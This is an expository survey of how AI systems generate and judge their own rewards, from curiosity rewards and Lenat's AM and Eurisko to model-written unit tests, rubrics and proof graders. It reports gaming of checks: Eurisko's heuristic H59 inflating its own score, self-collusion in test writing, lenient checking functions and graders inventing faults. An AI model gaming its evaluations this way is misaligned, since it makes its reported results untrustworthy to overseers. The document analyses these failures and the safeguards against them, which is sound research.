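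The defence also depends on something beyond prediction, because it justifies curiosity as a means to future goals. Researchers can therefore test curiosity by how well it serves those goals. In the large study, Atari scores provided this test, and in about a quarter of the games the best curious agents did no better than random ones. Someone could instead treat prediction as a final purpose, like Reichenbach's scientist who studies purely for pleasure, but then the scores would not count for or against it.

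### Learned and evolved rewards

A designer can also let a program search for the reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate the reward an agent learns from and the fitness by which its life is judged. For a given kind of learner, the best reward is

$$r^\star = \arg\max_r\ \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\big[F(h_{r,E})\big]$$

where $E$ is an environment drawn from a distribution $P$, and $h_{r,E}$ is the life history of an agent that learns from reward $r$ in that environment. $F$ gives the fitness of that history, and $\arg\max$ means the reward with the highest average fitness.

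The best reward for an agent can differ from the fitness function. Suppose fitness counts only meals, and an agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. An agent rewarded only for eating may take a long time to discover that drinking helps, so also rewarding it for drinking could lead to more meals. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) explains that Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively through the possible settings of the reward and found that the best one could differ from the fitness function and still be advantageous. In their hungry-thirsty task, according to *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the best rewards reflected both what the environments had in common and particular features of how the agent interacted with them. Later researchers replaced the exhaustive search with faster methods. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent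 Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) mentions examples that use gradients and evolution strategies.

*Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (2020) applies the idea to curiosity itself. An outer loop searches through small programs that calculate a reward $\hat r_t$ from the agent's experience. In an inner loop, an agent learns from $\hat r_t$ by ordinary reinforcement learning. The outer loop then scores the program by the task reward that the agent collected over its life,

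$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t,$$

or by a similar measure, such as average performance in the last few trials. To save time, the search predicts from a program's structure how well it will do and tries the most promising ones first.

In these systems the rule for curiosity is no longer fixed, and the search tests it as well as applying it. If a rule leads agents to watch static, they collect little reward and the search drops the rule, without a person having to notice the fault. People still choose the environments and the outer standard, which is the fitness $F$ or the task reward $r_t$, and the search cannot revise either. If no environment contains anything like a noisy television, the search can keep a rule that would fail in front of one.

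An outer standard does not need an author, since animals get theirs from natural selection. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) contrasts AI, where an engineer provides the reward function, with biology, where researchers ultimately attribute motivation to evolution over many generations. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise reasons that nature defines no reward function, so evolution must have produced some kind of intrinsic preferences. Natural selection acts from outside the individual animal's learning. An animal that dies while exploring learns nothing from the result, although later generations may be more cautious because it left fewer offspring.

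## Programs that judge what is interesting

Researchers can test a curiosity reward by measuring how much task reward agents collect under it. Pure mathematics has no such score. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) points out that a computer can easily generate endless true theorems from a set of axioms. The difficulty is knowing which of them mathematicians would find interesting. MINIMO could not identify those theorems, but other programs have a measure of interest, and a few can revise it.

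### AM

AM, which Doug Lenat built at Stanford, was an early program that judged what is interesting. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to develop new mathematical concepts (Lenat, *AM*, 1976). It began with 115 concepts, such as the union of two sets, and about 250 heuristics. Some heuristics proposed small tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalising it. AM kept these tasks in order of priority, each with the reasons for doing it (Lenat, *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*). Other heuristics judged the results for usefulness and "interestingness" (Lenat and Brown, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*), and AM added the results to its vocabulary.

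AM looked for pairs of equal sets and found very few. It then used a heuristic to loosen the idea of equality and arrived at "has the same length as", a first step towards numbers. In one hour it rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also arrived at the statement that every whole number above 1 has exactly one factorisation into primes.

AM proposed concepts and judged how interesting they were, but Lenat had written the standard and AM could not change it. It was also unclear how much the standard had contributed to AM's results. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that Lenat's techniques were obscure despite the program's impressive performance, which made it a poor basis for further research. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to explain its successes and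 failures. One such study might have switched off the heuristics for judging interest and counted how many known concepts AM still reached.

Lenat later gave his own explanation. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. The program for "set of sets" checked that an object and all its members were sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list" throughout, the result was a test for lists of lists, also a sensible concept. Lisp expresses elementary mathematics so concisely that small changes to these programs often produced something meaningful. As AM went on, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same changes mostly produced nonsense. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, wrote that this made AM's success look "much more like a fluke". If he was right, the results are weak evidence for AM's measure of interest, because even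 a poor measure will look good when many of the candidates are worth keeping.

### Eurisko

Lenat designed AM's successor, Eurisko, to discover heuristics as well as concepts. It stored both in the same format, so a heuristic could create, change or delete other heuristics. Each concept and heuristic had a score called Worth, from 0 to 1,000. At first the new heuristics were terrible, because Eurisko was altering blocks of code that could be over a page long. Lenat gradually divided the heuristics into labelled parts averaging about three lines each, and Eurisko's changes began to produce useful heuristics.

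Eurisko once tried to generalise a successful heuristic by replacing "and" with "or" in the quick test for when it might apply. The new version passed the test more often but was never any more useful. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, such as a ban on replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. It followed each of these only some of the time, recorded how well they worked, and made two permanent. Eurisko was testing its standards, since bad results could lead it to drop a rule.

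Eurisko's heuristics could inflate their own scores. One of the first that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not see why until he monitored it closely and found that whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Heuristics could alter any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard against this, so Lenat finally put a small amount of code where they could not modify it.

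Eurisko did best in a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. It simulated battles, compared the winning and losing fleets, and turned the differences into design rules, which it tested in further battles. The Worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100, for example, because ships could carry enough armour to make the guns harmless. In 1981 Eurisko's fleet of 96 mostly small ships won the national tournament, where most rivals had about 20 large ones. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

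Many of Eurisko's best ideas exploited the tournament's rules. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat accepted that such tricks had little to do with real navies, but the aim was to win the tournament. He reviewed the heuristics after every 12 hours or so of running, deleting bad ones and rewarding those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%.

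In mathematics, Eurisko considered about a thousand new concepts over 500 hours and judged 200 interesting. People who inspected these 200 agreed, but Eurisko found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that the subject was too well explored or that he had represented it too rigidly. Another possible reason is that Eurisko got no feedback in mathematics when it pursued dull concepts, whereas a lost battle could lower the Worth of a bad design rule.

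No generation of automated super-mathematicians followed, as Haase (1987) notes in *Discovery Systems*.

### FERMAT and EvoAbstract

In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) gave a program a result to aim for and had it search for a measure of interestingness. Their environment, FERMAT, treats the growth of a theory as a series of decisions. The state $S$ is a graph of all definitions, conjectures and theorems found so far, with links showing which ones the program used to make others. At each step the program applies one of nine rules for making definitions or four for making conjectures, or sends a conjecture to an automatic prover.

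A program can build new mathematical concepts by applying simple rules to existing ones. Adding 1 repeatedly gives addition, repeated addition gives multiplication, and requiring the two numbers in a multiplication to be equal gives squaring. The number of possible steps grows very quickly, so the program needs a way to choose which concepts to work on. It uses a function $I(m,S)$ that scores how interesting item $m$ is in the context of theory $S$. The program favours high-scoring concepts as starting points, tries out a sample of the steps that use them, and tends to choose steps whose results also score highly.

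To decide which function is best, the researchers made a list of 180 items in number theory, mostly from an introductory textbook, and another of 67 items about a finite field, a number system with only 27 elements. The best measure is

$$I^\star = \arg\max_I\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(S_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $R$ is 1 if step $a_t$ produces an item on the list and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ can reduce the value of later finds. Singh and colleagues' search for the best reward has the same form, except that it uses fitness where this one uses rediscovery.

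The search method, EvoAbstract, builds on FunSearch and uses GPT-4o-mini to write the measures as Python functions. The researchers use each function to guide a program, then score the function by how many listed items the program finds. Every eight rounds, the model also extracts useful pieces of code from the best functions so that later functions can reuse them.

The table gives the average number of listed items found in 60 seconds from three starting points. People wrote the novelty and comprehensibility measures for HR, a theory-formation program from 2000. A concept's comprehensibility is 1 divided by the number of steps needed to build it.

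| Measure of interest | Zero, successor and equality | Basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random steps) | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Novelty | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
| Comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Five HR measures, equally weighted | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| Written by GPT-4o, average of 64 | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| Written by GPT-4o, best of 64 | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
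| Evolved by FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| Evolved by EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

With the evolved measures, the program found more than twice as many items as with any HR measure when it started from basic arithmetic, but only slightly more when it started from zero. Evolution seems to have mattered more than the reuse of code. EvoAbstract beat FunSearch only on arithmetic, by 1.57 items, and its four runs there had a standard deviation of 10.5. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that reusing code sped up early progress but later made it hard for the model to produce anything different.

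The best EvoAbstract measure for the first starting point is a weighted sum:

$$\begin{aligned} I = c\,(&0.2\,\text{influence} + 0.15\,\text{depth} + 0.15\,\text{connectivity}\\ &+ 0.1\,\text{age} + 0.1\,\text{inputs} + 0.1\,\text{proven} + 0.1\,\text{uniqueness}\\ &+ 0.1\,\text{complexity} + 0.05\,\text{balance} + 0.05\,\text{rule variety}) \end{aligned}$$

The factor $c$ is 1.3 for a concept and 1.2 for a conjecture. Influence is the number of items that a concept came from or led to, divided by one more than the number of concepts and conjectures in the theory. A concept with 8 such items in a theory of 31 concepts and conjectures gets 0.25, which adds 0.05 to the sum. Some parts do not measure what their names suggest. "Uniqueness" compares a concept's examples only with its own non-examples. Since nothing can be both an example and a non-example of the same concept, any concept with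 nine different examples gets 0.9.

With these measures, the program got from zero and "add 1" to multiplication and divisibility, and from basic arithmetic to prime numbers. It found few of the listed conjectures. It also rated equality too highly, which filled the theory with redundant statements.

The program searches for a measure of what is interesting, but people chose the list of concepts that earn credit, and the search cannot revise it. A new and important concept earns no credit if it is missing from the list, so the score rewards a program for rediscovering textbook concepts. Tsoukalas and colleagues hope that better versions will lead to new mathematics. A measure evolved on number theory would be more convincing if it also worked in another field, but each score in the table comes from the starting point used in the search.

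### Tasks chosen by a model of human interest

GPT-4o's own measures of interest did little better than random steps on average, partly because they favoured complicated, well-connected items. But recognising an interesting task may be easier than writing a formula for interest. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) used a language model only to recognise interesting tasks, reasoning that such models had been trained on a great deal of what people say about what is interesting or boring.

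Learning progress alone cannot make this distinction. An agent that has learned to collect one piece of wood can make progress on collecting two, then three. OMNI estimates which tasks the agent is making progress on, gives the language model a list of tasks the agent already does well, and asks which others would be interesting next. It then concentrates practice on tasks that are both learnable and interesting. In simulated worlds with many trivial variations, agents trained this way did better than agents that chose tasks at random or by learning progress alone. The researchers had decided which tasks were trivial, so the experiment mainly tested whether the language model's judgement agreed with theirs.

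OMNI chooses from a given set of tasks. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), Faldor, Zhang and colleagues had language models invent the tasks. A model takes earlier tasks that an agent learned or failed and describes a new one in words. It then writes code for the simulated environment, the reward and a test for success. Another check compares the new task with similar ones in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly different. The agent trains on the tasks that remain, and the results influence later proposals.

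The models therefore write both the task and the standard for completing it. If a task is to climb onto a platform and the test checks only the robot's height, a robot that jumps beside the platform will pass. Repeated failure can reveal a problem but may not show whether the task is too hard or the test is broken. As with robots' success detectors, a false success can do more harm than a false failure.

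### Open-endedness and its observer

Researchers call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new and worth having. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines this more exactly, relative to an observer that sees the system's products one after another and tries to predict later ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting product $T$ after seeing the first $t$.

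The products are novel if they become harder to predict from any fixed point. For every $t$ and every $T > t$, there must be a later $T' > T$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

They are learnable if seeing more of them always helps, so that whenever $t < t' < T$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

A system is open-ended for an observer if its output is novel to that observer and the observer can learn from it. A series of coin tosses is not novel, because the thousandth toss is no harder to predict than the tenth. A series of topology papers might be open-ended for a mathematician but not for a toddler, who could not learn from it. It would not be novel to someone who already knew every result.

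The definition lets its user choose the observer and what counts as an error. Its conditions, novelty and learnability, do not require the products to be worth having, so a program that produced ever more intricate wallpaper could qualify. Rewards for prediction have the same limitation. OMNI in effect uses a language model as a stand-in for a human observer. The model can misjudge what people find interesting, and a survey could reveal such errors, but measuring novelty or learnability would not.

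### Mathematics without a stated objective

Mathematicians have no agreed list of concepts still to be discovered, so a program meant to find new ones cannot use a score like FERMAT's. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, consider what could guide it. They represent all provable statements as points in a network, connected by steps of logic. If a program starts with 10 statements and repeatedly joins them in pairs with "and", it has about 100 after one step, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. All of these are true if the first 10 are, but hardly any are interesting.

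Human mathematics is a tiny part of this network. Barkeshli and colleagues ask whether something in the network's structure distinguishes that part, such as having results that many others depend on. If so, a program could in principle find important mathematics without being told what people value. They do not assume that such a distinction exists, and they compare the history of mathematics to biological evolution, which was constrained by natural laws but also depended heavily on chance. Wolfram is also unsure how much mathematicians' interests reflect abstract principles rather than the subject's social history. Where they reflect that history, a program would need people or their writings as a guide.

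The essay lists ten criteria for a program that discovers mathematics on its own. The program should propose theorems and definitions, select a few as its discoveries, and give reasons for its choices. One possible reason is that a theorem shortens the proofs of others. This resembles Schmidhuber's compression reward, which an agent gets for finding a shorter description of its history. For example, if 50 proofs each contain the same 20 steps, those steps add up to 1,000. Proving them once as a lemma takes 20 steps and citing the lemma in each proof takes another 50, which saves 930 steps.

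This measure needs no list of known concepts, but its value depends on which proofs are already in the library. The criteria also require a program to add its discoveries to its own knowledge and continue without limit. Such a program could fill the library with dull theorems that share a step, and the lemma for that step would then score well. H59 raised its own Worth in a similar way, by changing the records from which Eurisko calculated it.

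Barkeshli and colleagues therefore also require independent criteria to validate the choice of discoveries, including evaluation by people. Human evaluation is hard to combine with unlimited growth because people can read only so many theorems, which is the limit Sutton warned of. Language models could read more, and Barkeshli and colleagues have several of them rate existing discovery programs against the ten criteria. But those models learned what is interesting largely from human writing, so their ratings may be least reliable for mathematics unlike any people have written.

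## Models that write their own tests and grading criteria

Language models can now write the standards for judging code, advice and proofs, as well as apply them. They write tests for programs, functions that check task results, and rubrics for medical advice. Developers use the resulting scores as training rewards, so a model that writes a poor standard may then learn from it.

### Tests for code

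A unit test runs a program on one input and compares the result with an expected output. For a sorting program, the input might be [3, 1, 2] and the expected output [1, 2, 3]. A test can be bad in two ways. If it expects [1, 3, 2], correct programs will fail it. If it checks only that an empty list stays empty, most faulty programs will pass.

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, a method that trains one model to write both programs and tests. For each training problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and every program runs on every test. A program counts as correct if it passes all the reference tests that come with the problem. If every correct program passes a test the model wrote, the test's reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it. If any correct program fails the test, the reward is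 minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

Suppose 6 of the 16 programs are correct. A test earns 7 if all 6 pass it and 7 of the wrong ones fail. It earns 0 if every program passes. A test with a mistaken expected output earns −4 if a correct program fails it and 4 wrong ones pass. A mistaken test that every program fails also earns 0, so the reward doesn't distinguish it from a test that every program passes.

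The researchers derived this reward by asking when the model's tests would help it choose among its own programs. The model picks the program that passes the most tests. This works if a correct program is more likely than a wrong one to pass a randomly chosen test, and the difference between the two probabilities is

$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}$$

Here $p_u$ is the share of tests that are correct, $p_{01}$ is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $p_{00}$ is the chance that it passes a wrong test. If $\mu$ is positive and the tests are independent, a correct program will almost always rank above a wrong one, given enough tests.

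A set of tests can therefore be useful even if most of them are wrong. If 40% are correct, $p_{01}$ is 0.4 and $p_{00}$ is 0.1, then $\mu$ is 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18. But if $p_{00}$ is 0.5, $\mu$ is −0.06, and adding tests makes the choice worse. This could happen when a model misreads a problem in the same way while writing the program and the test. For engineering simulations, *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the program and the calculation meant to check it had the same error or untested assumption in 28.5% of the failed submissions it analyses.

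CURE raised the share of correct tests by 37.8 percentage points and the share of correct programs by 5.3, averaged over two Qwen models and five sets of programming problems. Accuracy rose by 9.0 points when the models used 16 of their own tests to choose among 16 programs. Wang, Yang and colleagues also used tests from a trained 4-billion-parameter model as the only source of reward for training a larger one, and the gains were comparable to those from reference tests. The smaller model had learned to write tests with the help of reference tests, so the larger one still benefited from them indirectly.

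A single model that writes both programs and tests could also earn reward by writing tests that its programs will easily pass. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this self-collusion in *Code-A1*. Hiding the program while the model writes the tests can guard against this, but the tests may then miss bugs specific to that program. Code-A1 instead trains two models with opposing rewards. The coder earns more reward when its program passes the tests, and the tester, which can read the program, earns more when the program fails.

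The tester could now gain by writing tests that require impossible outputs, so the system runs a reference solution on each input and uses its output wherever the tester predicted the wrong one. Half of the tester's reward depends on the share of its tests that are valid and half on how hard they are. Rewarding only validity made the tests trivial and inflated the coder's rewards, while rewarding only difficulty made training erratic.

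The table gives average accuracy on three programming benchmarks.

| Model size (billions) | Before training | Supplied tests | One model writes both | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3 | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7 | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 beats supplied tests by at most about one point. The paper describes the supplied tests as human-annotated, but the training problems come from KodCode, a dataset its creators call synthetic, so the comparison may not be with careful human work.

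In one example, model-written tests did catch a bug that the supplied tests missed. The task was to find every set of three numbers in a list that add up to zero, without listing any set twice. A program passed all the supplied tests even though it mishandled duplicates. Later in training, the tester proposed lists such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which exposed the bug.

### Tasks that come with a checking function

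Testing an agent that uses software tools takes more than pairs of inputs and outputs. For example, if the agent is asked to exchange an item in an online shop, the test must inspect the shop's records afterwards. Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, had a model explore environments of this kind and write its own practice tasks. Each task has an instruction in words, a checking function in Python, a sample solution and three failure cases. The system keeps a task only if the sample solution passes the checking function and all three failure cases fail it.

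The sample solution guards against impossible tasks, much as Alice in asymmetric self-play can set only tasks she has just carried out. The failure cases guard against checking functions that accept too much. To measure the effect of each part, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B write tasks for a simulated shop, varying which parts were included. When they required only a checking function that ran, 47.7% of the tasks remained. This fell to 9.5% when they also required a sample solution that passed, and to 5.2% when the failure cases also had to fail.

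One of the researchers then inspected 50 attempts at tasks from each version. Adding the sample solution removed many impossible tasks but increased the number of false successes. A checking function that accepts everything will accept any sample solution, so this filter favoured lenient functions. In some cases an agent could pass without doing anything. With the failure cases added, the researcher found no false successes, although 50 attempts are too few to rule out a rate of a few per cent.

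Many false failures remained, mostly because instructions left out necessary information. For example, an instruction might ask the agent to return "one of my latest orders" while the checking function accepts only a particular order. The filter cannot detect this because it runs the sample solution and failure cases against the checking function without comparing any of them with the instruction.

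The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 of its own tasks and tested it on tasks other researchers had written. The table gives success rates on a single attempt. In the comparison method, the model proposed tasks without exploring first and judged its own attempts.

| Environment | Before training | Own tasks, own judgements | Own tasks, checking functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20.3% | 27.6% | 31.8% |
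| Web browsing | 16.2% | 14.0% | 44.9% |
| Online shop | 8.9% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Airline bookings | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Average | 12.0% | 12.9% | 23.5% |

Web browsing accounts for more than 60% of the average gain. The methods compared also differ in two ways at once, because the better one explores the environment and uses code to check the results.

### Judging one's own answers

Developers have no program that can check most conversational answers, so they have tried using the model as its own judge. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) describes an early example, Anthropic's method for training a harmless assistant. The model answers a provocative request, criticises its answer according to a written principle, and revises it. Training on the revisions improves the model's first answers. The model then uses the principles to choose the better answer from each of many pairs, and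 developers use these choices to train a second model that supplies the reward. The model took over from people in judging harmlessness, but people wrote the principles, and human judgements still determined which answers counted as helpful.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) also trained the model to judge answers. They started with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and trained it on human-written conversations and examples of grading. The model then wrote several answers to each new prompt and scored them out of five on a scale the researchers had written. They trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answers to its lowest-scoring ones, and used the improved model to judge the next round.

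When GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the model won 9.94% of the time before any self-rewarding, 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. The experiment stopped after two rounds, so it doesn't show how long the gains would have continued. The answers also more than doubled in length, and automatic judges often favour longer answers.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) added a third role, in which the model compares pairs of its own judgements, decides which is better, and trains on these decisions to become a better judge. The length-adjusted score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a similar test rose from 22.9% to 39.4% over four rounds, with a gain in every round. A stronger language model again judged the final results.

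In these designs, the answer, the judgement of it and the check on that judgement can all contain the same mistake. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, call the result a self-confirming loop. They describe an experiment in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside information. Informational change fell by 55% over the rounds, but a single outside check in the third round restored progress.

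Models may also favour their own writing. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. However, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and they considered their data too limited to establish a general bias. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found stronger evidence in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They trained models to get better or worse at recognising their own summaries, and the better a model was at this, the more it favoured them.

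A model may prefer its own work because that work is better. To measure the bias, researchers therefore need a separate judgement of quality, such as human ratings. A self-rewarding system has no such comparison, so it may reward a familiar style as if it were quality.

### Rubrics as rewards

Developers can also turn a rubric's verdicts into a training reward. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and a judge decides that an answer either meets it ($c_j = 1$) or does not ($c_j = 0$), the reward can be

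$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose a patient asks about sudden chest pain. A rubric might give 5 points for advising the patient to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for plain language. An answer that meets only the last two criteria earns 5 of 10 points, a score of 0.5. If the rubric's author forgot to include the ambulance criterion, the same answer would score 1, and training would encourage it.

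Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models this way on questions in medicine and science. Language models wrote the rubrics, using reference answers as a guide to what a good answer contains. On a medical benchmark, this improved results by up to about 30% compared with asking a judge for a single overall score.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write rubrics without this help. It used 1,147 pairs of answers, and people had preferred one answer in each pair. Experts wrote a rubric for each instruction without seeing the answers. Language models then chose between the answers with no rubric, their own rubric, or the experts' rubric. The table gives the share of choices that matched people's preferences.

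| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Some judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers had selected many pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident.

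One instruction was to calculate the savings on 120,000 over 30 years, but it gave no interest rate. The experts' rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model's rubric rewarded a correct calculation, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%. The judge applied the model's rubric correctly, but that rubric left out the most important requirement.

More computation did not help much. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Another model, Gemini-3-Flash, reached 75.4% with two of the experts' criteria, chosen at random, but only 58.0% with a full rubric of its own. The difference would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, since these pairs were chosen to mislead judges. Scoring the judges by human preferences may also favour criteria that people wrote.

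Results in specialised fields are more mixed. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) generates rubrics for financial research and matched between 40.7% and 80.8% of experts' criteria, depending on the benchmark. Some other methods covered more of the experts' topics when the required values did not have to match, but one of these methods agreed least with experts' scores on all three benchmarks. Listing more criteria therefore does not guarantee better grading. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that generated medical rubrics miss detailed clinical criteria.

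In *PanCanBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of pancreatic cancer, model-written rubrics gave an average score 17.9 points higher than human-curated ones. The best model scored 95.2% with the model-written rubrics. But 18 of the 22 models moved by no more than one place in the ranking. A lenient rubric may therefore be good enough for comparing models but unsafe for deciding whether any of them is ready to advise patients.

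Human-written rubrics are not always the best available. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports that its method of constructing rubrics had a significantly higher win rate than human-written ones in a comparison with experts' preferences.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

If a grader stays fixed while the model it grades improves, the model may learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses. Training both can keep the grader useful, but something must then keep them from drifting towards the same mistakes. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) attempted this for mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. Models trained only to get final answers right often wrote invalid proofs and accepted proofs with obvious errors.

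The researchers wrote a rubric that gives a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound overall but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A grader then learned to describe a proof's faults and predict the mathematicians' score. If the true score is $s$ and the prediction is $s'$, the grader earns

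$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

provided its response has the right format.

This reward does not depend on whether the faults are real. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it omits a short calculation. A grader that predicts 0.5 because of an imaginary error elsewhere gets the full reward. The researchers therefore had mathematicians score the grader's written analyses as well, and trained a second model to predict those scores by checking whether the reported faults exist and justify the grade. The reward now multiplies $R_{\text{score}}$ by the second model's score, $R_{\text{meta}}$, so a correct grade with an invented explanation gets little.

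With this change, the second grader's average rating of the first grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first grader's scores remained as accurate as before. But the second grader's ratings had been part of the training reward, so the increase shows that the first grader learned to write analyses that the second rates highly. New ratings from mathematicians would have been better evidence that the analyses had become more truthful.

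The researchers next trained a generator to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. The reward, for a response in the right format, is

$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}(s',s)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_Y = s$ is now the first grader's score for the proof and $s'$ is the generator's own score. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. If the proof is worthless and the generator says so for good reasons, it earns 0.24, and if it claims the proof is perfect, it earns nothing. For a proof worth 0.5, an accurate assessment earns 0.62 in total, while claiming a perfect score earns at most 0.50. The generator therefore gains by admitting faults, and gains more by correcting them. It would gain most of all from a flawed proof that the grader mistook for a perfect one.

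As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the grader needed new examples. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling in steps:

- The grader analyses each new proof many times.
- The second grader's role is to check every analysis that reports a fault, also several times, and a majority must confirm the fault.
- If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof receives that score.
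- If no analysis finds a real fault, the proof receives 1.
- The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to mathematicians.

Repeated analysis helps catch faults that the grader detects only some of the time. If it has a 10% chance of finding a fault in each analysis, 64 independent analyses will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the grader never detects a certain kind of fault, the procedure will label proofs with only that kind of fault as perfect and train the next grader on those labels. Automatic labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds of training, and the researchers report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments when checked.

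For the hardest problems, the final model starts with 64 proofs and analyses each one 64 times. In each round it selects the 64 best proofs and pairs each with eight of its analyses, favouring analyses that report faults. It then writes a revised proof for each pair, 512 in all. It stops after 16 rounds or when a proof passes all 64 analyses. Mathematicians graded the final proofs.

| Competition | Result | Share of points |
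|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 solved, minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The first two results reached the gold-medal standard. On the Putnam, the model scored 118 out of 120 and the best human contestant scored 90, although contestants cannot generate and revise hundreds of proofs. These results are much stronger evidence than the model's lead over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on another set of 91 problems, where DeepSeek's own grader judged the proofs.

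People supplied the rubrics for both graders and the first scores for proofs and analyses. They also set the competition problems and graded the final answers. The automatic rounds show that a system can extend human labels to harder cases for a while, but not that it could have started without those labels.

### Revising a criterion that proves wrong

Human graders sometimes develop their standards as they grade. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied nine people using a tool to evaluate language models' output. The participants needed criteria to grade the output, but grading it also changed their criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift. For example, a manager who asked for short replies to customers might see one that omits the refund deadline. She may decide that completeness matters more, and would then have reason to regrade the replies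 she has already approved.

Drift can make a standard better or worse. The manager might learn what customers need, or she might get used to poor replies and stop noticing their faults. A fixed rubric prevents both. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had their experts write rubrics without seeing any answers, so the experts couldn't tailor the criteria to a favourite, but they also couldn't learn anything from the answers.

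The best evidence that models can revise a faulty standard comes from unit tests. In CURE, a test that rejects a correct program can earn a negative reward, and the model becomes less likely to write tests like it. Code-A1 replaces a mistaken expected output, and its tester learned to write a test that exposed a gap in the supplied tests. In both, reference tests or a reference solution determine what is wrong. The model also learns to write better tests for a fixed purpose, separating correct programs from incorrect ones.

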